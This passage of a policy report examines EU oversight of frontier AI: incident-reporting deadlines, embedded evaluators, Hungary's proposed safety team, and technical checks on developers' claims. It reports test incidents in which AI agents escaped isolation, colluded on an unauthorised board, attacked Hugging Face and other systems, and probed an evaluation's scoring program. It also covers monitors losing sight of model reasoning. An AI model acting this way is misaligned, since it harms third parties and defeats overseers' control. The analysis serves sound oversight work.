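If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the new version. In the example, the April retraining and the May tools would both require this if they made a material difference. The company decides in the first instance what counts as material. If it discovers a problem later, it only has to update the report within a reasonable time. The company must give the Office access to the updated report within five business days of finishing it.

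The Code also opens models on the market to outside researchers. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for selecting applicants. This access could be a cheap source of early warnings about jailbreaks. The Code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate, and a company can withhold access for risks on which its model is similarly safe to an older one. Researchers also have no right to see models that a company uses only internally.

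### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Code turns the Act's duty to report serious incidents into deadlines for signatories, which run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
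| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply if the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model contributed to the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The report must analyse the causes, including any safeguards that failed.

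The five-day deadline probably matters most now. In October, Virkkunen said the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

Because the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's role, a company with poor monitoring can report later than a careful one without missing a deadline. On 30 July, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The Anadolu Agency reported that some of these tests dated back to April. If Anthropic learned of the break-ins only in July, a report that month could still have been on time.

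A failed attack can reveal as much about a model as a successful one, but the Code does not require a separate report for a near miss. A company would probably have to tell the Office about a failed attack, such as the attempt on a software project during the British institute's tests, only as part of a wider pattern or in an updated Model Report.

Companies that have not signed the Code could also argue that a break-in without lasting damage is not a serious incident. The Act's definition covers harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, but does not expressly mention cybersecurity breaches.

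### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills, so OpenAI's own researchers were running the models. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident, as did METR and Redwood Research, an American non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What a European authority could have learned |
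|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | Nothing without a warning from one of the companies |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | That a breach had taken place |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | Whatever OpenAI chose to tell it that day |
| 25 July | The Code's five-day deadline, counted from 20 July | The likely cause, the known harm and OpenAI's response |
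| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports | How the agents had worked together |

The deadline of 25 July may not have applied, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models in testing. On 31 July Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them of their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials did not say how long before publication they had heard, or how much the companies had told them. Benifei's complaint about learning of the attack from a company's blog may still be accurate for the European Parliament.

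METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

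To reach these findings, METR needed records of what individual agents had written and done. An evaluator with access only to the finished model could have tested whether it could carry out such an attack, but could not have established what happened in July. A European authority investigating a similar incident would therefore need the company's logs, and would have to request them before they were deleted. The Commission can now request such logs from a provider, but it did not have that power in July.

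OpenAI's staff did not connect the attack to their agents until a week after it ended. An outside evaluator in the same building might have done no better without monitoring the agents' network traffic in real time. The British institute took three days to notice its own runaway agents.

### Questions about incidents and monitoring

Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on 9 October. In her speech she mentioned incidents in which agents had escaped the control of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico. The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents. It had already sent general questions about safety to providers in August.

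In November the Commission asked the two companies for more. Uuk, summarising an article in the news outlet Rapporteur, reports that it wanted to know:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- what lay behind reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

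The number of incidents matters because the public knows mainly about those that a company or a victim chose to disclose. The question about effects in the EU could help establish whether the Commission has authority over an incident that began in an American test.

Monitorability is a newer concern. Developers often use software to check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is about to break the rules. If the reasoning becomes shorter, less clear or less faithful to what the model does, it gives the software less useful evidence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already become harder to monitor, and the company said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability, according to Martino Lena.

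The Commission could check that promise more easily if it knew what share of misbehaviour a developer's monitors catch. Suppose a developer plants 100 examples of misbehaviour and its monitors catch 95 of them in one model but only 80 in the next. The detection rate falls by less than a sixth, but the number of missed cases rises from 5 to 20. If the Office received such figures for every new model, it could set a limit in advance and ask for stronger safeguards once a model crossed it.

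Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to move from questions to formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. The case would then focus on how the companies had managed their tests, but they could still object that the tests themselves fall outside the Act.

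### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer's organisation with continuing access to its models and staff. While an ordinary external evaluator might get a finished model for 20 days, an embedded one could see early versions during training, read reports of strange behaviour and ask engineers why they cancelled a test. Brundage and colleagues propose private audits that would also involve continuous monitoring at the higher assurance levels, though the auditors would check a company's claims against a stated standard.

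In September Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

There is little public evidence so far that either company has carried out its pledge. Neither appears to have announced who its evaluators are or what they may publish. Shortly before EU ministers met on 1 December, Amodei published another essay calling for independent experts to take part in development and testing, according to the Hungarian news site 444.

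Hungary circulated an informal discussion paper in October proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts, as Rapporteur first reported. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian technology minister, told reporters that the team could join a company's work during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop development of a model it considered dangerous. He argued that voluntary pledges by developers were not enough and that governments had to take over these initiatives.

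According to Calea Europeană, the paper also proposes a network of national contact points for when a provider loses control of a model. The network would be useful even without FAST, because a developer whose agent attacked a hospital in Hungary during a test in California would know whom to call.

| | Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Hungary's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluators | Presumably each company | Presumably the EU, from experts with security clearance |
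| Who pays | No public terms | No public terms, but probably taxpayers |
| What they see | The company's work from inside, to an unspecified depth | Models in development and testing |
| Whom they may tell | No public terms | Presumably an EU authority |
| Whether they can halt anything | No known power to do so | Yes, they could slow or stop development |

The Hungarian plan would require companies to accept the evaluators, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, which relays a Politico report. The ministers discussed AI safety on 1 December, but there is no sign that they adopted the proposal.

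### Capture and secrecy

The main benefit of embedded evaluators is that the AI Office can learn of incidents sooner. Suppose an evaluator notices that a model in training has contacted an unknown server. If the evaluator is allowed to call the AI Office, the Office can warn the server's owner the same day. Otherwise, the company might spend a week investigating before it accepts that its model was involved, and then take the five days the Code allows for reporting.

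Evaluators' right to report a severe danger to an authority is probably the most important term of any agreement with a company, because the company could give them access to everything and still use a confidentiality clause to keep a danger secret. The agreement could let evaluators report such a danger without the company's permission, in a short message that leaves out technical details to protect trade secrets.

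People who work in the same office for months also tend to adopt their colleagues' views. They may come to see a risky shortcut as normal, or hope for a job at the company. For this reason, the American nuclear regulator limits how long the inspectors it stations at power plants can stay at one site. The EU could set a similar limit for evaluators, pay them from public funds, and require a cooling-off period before they could join the company.

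Rotation requires more staff, though. If FAST placed four people at each of ten companies, it would need 40, about as many as the AI Office's whole safety unit. It could start with the two or three companies whose models are most capable.

Even a well-protected evaluator needs a standard to judge the company by. Martino Lena points out that additional experts would still judge models by standards that the providers set. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the judgements developers have to make that science alone can't settle, such as when to stop testing. Companies would explain each choice, and the Office could compare their choices. The list would also show embedded evaluators which decisions to watch.

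### The power to stop development

An evaluator who can stop a dangerous test may prevent harm within minutes, while one who can only write a report has to persuade somebody else first. But stopping the development of a model is a much bigger step. A mistaken order to halt a test might waste a few days' work, whereas halting a large training run by mistake could leave expensive computers idle for weeks, and the company would probably demand compensation.

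Evaluators with the power to halt a test would share the blame if they let one continue and it went wrong. Some might then halt tests too often, and engineers might tell them less. One compromise would let evaluators halt a test for up to 48 hours while an authority outside the company decided whether to extend the pause. Engineers would have less reason to hide a problem if it led to a short pause rather than the end of their project.

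The AI Act does not provide for such a team. The Commission's powers do not include placing officials permanently inside a company, and they probably do not cover models that have never been on the market. Hungary's plan would therefore need a change to the Act, a new law or the companies' consent.

Even a new law would be hard to enforce in the United States, where most frontier developers work. EU officials can't enter an office in California without permission. The EU could make admission of its experts a condition of selling models in Europe, but a company might then delay its European release or ask the US government for help. The US government could also block the experts by restricting foreign nationals' access to a model, as it did in June. Bloomberg expects even the planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions, because President Trump has accused the EU of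 using its technology laws to target American companies.

A revision of the Code could achieve part of Hungary's aim sooner. It could require signatories that host embedded evaluators to let those evaluators contact the AI Office directly and to publish who pays them. The evaluators would have no power to stop a model, and companies could avoid the requirement by leaving the Code.

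## Technical checks on what developers claim

In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders on AI safety. They argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about computing power and evaluation results. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had said in September that Europe would work on verification with Canada, the UK and other partners, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026).

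Suppose a provider claims that training its new model took 7.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25, that the model solved 4 of 50 hacking tasks, and that customers get the same model it tested. An authority could check much of this with ordinary methods, such as reading records and repeating tests. Stronger checks need either secure hardware, which Google and outside evaluators have tried on one commercial model, or mathematical proofs, which are still too slow for the largest models.

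### How much computing power went into training

A provider that expects to cross the threshold must send the Commission an estimate and explain its method, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the total includes fine-tuning and producing synthetic training data. A provider could therefore report a total below the threshold by leaving one of these out.

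The cheapest check is to estimate the same total in several ways. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, suggest comparing an estimate based on the model with one based on the hardware. If the model has 100 billion parameters and learned from 13 trillion tokens, the first estimate is

6 × (10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) = 7.8 × 10^24 operations.

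For the second, suppose the company used 10,000 chips for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and reached 40% of that speed on average:

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations.

Electricity use gives a third estimate. If 10,000 such chips need about 10 megawatts, they would use about 7,200 megawatt-hours in 30 days. A bill for twice that amount would suggest a longer run or more chips.

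The first two estimates differ by only a third, but one is below the threshold and the other above it. Erben and colleagues note that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, so the comparison can't settle a case near the threshold. It can expose a large understatement, and the study treats a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The comparison also relies on the provider's own figures, so a provider that falsified all of them consistently would pass.

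Records from the cloud company that rented out the chips would be more independent. They show how many chips a customer had, how they were connected and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the size of a training run. These records are less useful if the developer owns the cloud, as Google does, or splits the work between several clouds. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers could instead volunteer these records as proof.

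### Hashes and replayed training steps

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and with a secure hash function, nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A company could give the authority the hash of its training records on the day it made them and keep the records themselves secret. If the company had to hand over the records a year later, the authority could recompute the hash and see whether anyone had altered them. This check costs almost nothing, but it doesn't show that the records were true when the company made them.

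The authority can test developers' claims about training by replaying part of it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records fingerprints of the model and its data at every training step, then repeats a random 1% of the steps and checks that each gives the recorded result. A trainer who falsified one step would usually escape detection, but if 300 steps were falsified, the software would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of repeating at least one of them.

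The method lengthened training by at most 19% on a model with 2 billion parameters. The model in the example is 50 times larger, and Liu and Sharma did not test anything near that size. Their fast version also depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computers, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge its output. *OVIG* (2026) points out that training systems built for speed do not easily repeat a calculation bit for bit, so exact replay is also difficult. An authority that tolerated small differences would leave some room for cheating.

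None of these methods finds a model that the provider never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider detecting hidden computing capacity the hardest part of verification, because satellites may fail to identify data centres that use less than about 10 megawatts. The training run in the example would fit in a data centre that small.

### Whether a reported score is correct

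To check the claim about break-in tasks, the authority would first ask for the prompts, settings, scoring software and full transcripts. It could then count the successes itself and look for tasks that the company left out. These checks would show that the score follows from the records, but the company may still have omitted a less flattering run. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published the best score. If a company filed the hash of its test plan in advance, it would find it harder to change afterwards which version and runs counted.

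The authority can then repeat some of the tests. Suppose a provider reports 100 results, of which 5 are false, and the authority re-runs *n* of them chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one false result is

1 − C(95, *n*) / C(100, *n*),

where C(100, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* results from 100. With 20 re-runs the chance is about 68%, and with 45 it is about 95%.

| False results among 100 | Chance of finding one with 20 re-runs | With 45 re-runs |
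|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 68% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | More than 99% |

The calculation assumes that:

- the provider fixes its results before it learns which ones the authority will repeat;
- the authority tests the same version of the model with the same settings;
- a re-run always exposes a false result and never contradicts a true one.

The last assumption is the least realistic. If a re-run exposed a false result only half the time, 20 re-runs would have about a 41% chance of finding one. True results can also fail to repeat if the settings differ, as Singapore and the US found in the first international joint test. Chance could easily explain why a second run solved 7 of 50 break-in tasks instead of 4. The authority should therefore decide before each re-run how large a difference it will accept.

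Random selection also works poorly against a company that falsifies only its most important result. The authority should always repeat the tests that the decision to release the model depended on, and choose the rest at random.

Computing costs need not be high. A successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on the British institute's hardest cyber test typically costs $168. At that price per run, 20 re-runs of ten runs each would cost about $34,000, and 45 would cost about $76,000, excluding staff.

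### A private test on a private model

An authority can easily re-run a published test, but it also needs secret tests. Running these through the developer's ordinary interface could reveal the questions to the developer, and handing the model's weights to the authority would put the weights at risk of theft.

A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is an area of a computer where the chip encrypts the data in memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed report with hashes of the software running inside the enclave. Anyone can use the manufacturer's certificate to check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

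Trask and colleagues used an enclave for what they believe was the first test of a company's secret model on another organisation's secret questions. Their method works as follows:

1. The developer can provide a mock version of the model, so that the evaluator can prepare the test without seeing the real one.
2. One side starts the enclave, and both check its attestation against the software they expect.
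3. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either can hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only permitted functions, which cannot send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on one NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark of the industry group MLCommons, and had never been given to a model before. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Staff of AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

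The pilot shows that the procedure can work, but it provides no evidence about the model's safety because the paper gives no scores. The pilot was still a large advance on a 2024 trial in which the British institute and Anthropic used GPT-2, an old public model, and five sample questions.

The pilot protected the evaluators less well than the method is meant to. Normally, the cloud operator and the chipmaker would have to work together to break an enclave's protection. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. Some of Gemini's software was also proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew about these weaknesses and accepted them. Most of the people who wrote the paper work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the software used in the pilot, but they describe the weaknesses openly.

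The enclave adds less than 5% to the computing cost. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle. The largest models also need many chips, and nobody in the pilot tried to protect a whole cluster. Enclaves work best for fixed sets of questions, because evaluators who want to improvise or train the model further would need approval for each new piece of code.

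*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device that would give similar guarantees and could also prove that a developer ran certain tests at regular intervals during training. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no chip can yet measure training reliably enough for a regulator.

### Whether customers get the tested model

Hashes and attestation could also help with the third claim. The company would register the hash of the weights it had tested, and the chips that serve customers would attest to the hash of the weights they had loaded. The authority would still have to trust the chipmaker and make sure that all customers' requests went to those chips.

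Honest changes to a product make hash checks harder to rely on. A company may save money by serving a compressed copy of a model, which behaves almost identically but has a different hash. It may also remove a filter, which makes the product more dangerous without changing the hash of the weights. The company would need to register every version it serves, including its filters and standing instructions.

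An authority that buys access as an ordinary customer can also check whether a provider has substituted a different model for the one it claims to serve. The authority sends the same few prompts many times and compares the pattern of answers with that from a trusted copy of the model. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) needs only five prompts and 250 requests, and it detected most of the complete substitutions across 240 pairs of models. Its false-alarm rate is set at 5%, so an authority that checked 20 honest services would expect to flag one of them wrongly.

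Model substitution seems to happen. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's open Llama models deviated from the reference weights. This finding is weak evidence about developers that serve their own models, and a service can deviate without being dishonest. *CertClaim* (2026) warns that several existing tests can mistake a change of settings for a different model.

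A company could cheat on only a few requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a service that sends a small share to a cheaper model. If that share were 2%, only about 5 of 250 test requests would reach the substitute. A company might also recognise the test prompts and send them to the right model. Comparing answers can therefore justify questioning the company, but it provides poor evidence for imposing a fine.

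### Proofs that a computation took place

A zero-knowledge proof would let a company show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing its weights. The company first commits to the weights, which fixes them much as a hash would. It then runs the model, expresses the calculation as a set of equations and generates a short proof that they all hold. The authority can check the proof in seconds. It has to trust the cryptography and the accuracy of the equations, but not the chipmaker or the company.

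Generating the proof is slow. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving a single pass through a text takes almost 15 minutes, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). Proving one step of fine-tuning takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a 30-day training run would take about 80 years on the same hardware.

Researchers are looking for faster ways to verify developers' claims. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to all of a model's intermediate values in milliseconds and then reveals only those along a path through the network. An older method takes 388 seconds to prove the whole calculation for the same model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) skips the training steps and proves how well the finished model performs on inputs an auditor chooses. This takes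 about two minutes per input for a model with 13 billion parameters, though that figure is the sum of separate measurements on synthetic data.

Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim that it can prove 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. The claim has not been peer reviewed. If it is right, proofs of individual answers could become practical long before proofs of training.

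### What a European verification laboratory would need

| Check | What it proves | What the authority must still trust | Main cost | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing records | The provider's figures fit together | The provider did not falsify all of them | Staff time | Ready |
| Re-running tests | Others can reproduce the score | The provider supplied the right model | Computing and staff time | Ready |
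| Hashes | A file has not changed | The file was accurate at the start | Almost nothing | Ready |
| Comparing answers | A service behaves like the reference model | The reference copy, and unchanged settings | A few hundred requests | Useful as a warning |
| Enclaves and attestation | The agreed software ran in private | The chipmaker and cloud operator | Contracts and code review | First pilots |
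| Replaying training steps | The sampled steps match the log | The recording software | Up to 19% more training time | Tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The stated calculation took place | The cryptography and the equations | Up to about 1,000 times the computing time | Research |

The laboratory would need its own computers to re-run open models and host enclaves. A model too large for one server would also need encrypted connections between servers. Neither the developer nor its cloud company should run these computers. This independence would correct the main weakness of the Google pilot. Europe would still depend on American chipmakers for attestation.

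The number of staff needed depends mostly on the number of re-runs. If each took a specialist two days, 20 re-runs for each of 15 models a year would take 600 working days, or just under three full-time posts. Doing 45 re-runs per model would take about six posts. The laboratory would also need a few engineers who understand secure hardware and data centres, and they may be harder to find than people who can run a benchmark.

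The Commission's existing powers cover the provider's records and, for models on the market, access to the model and its infrastructure. They do not clearly extend to a separate cloud company, so the laboratory would need that company's consent, a new law or help from another government. Before a model's release, the laboratory would also need the developer's consent.

The AI Office could begin the inexpensive checks now by asking providers for the hash of every version they release, comparing their estimates of computing power, re-running a sample of their results and buying anonymous access to their services. An enclave test of a current model on neutral hardware would be a sensible next step, because the main components exist and providers already worry about theft. Secure clusters for the largest models, replay of frontier training runs and proofs of training still need research.
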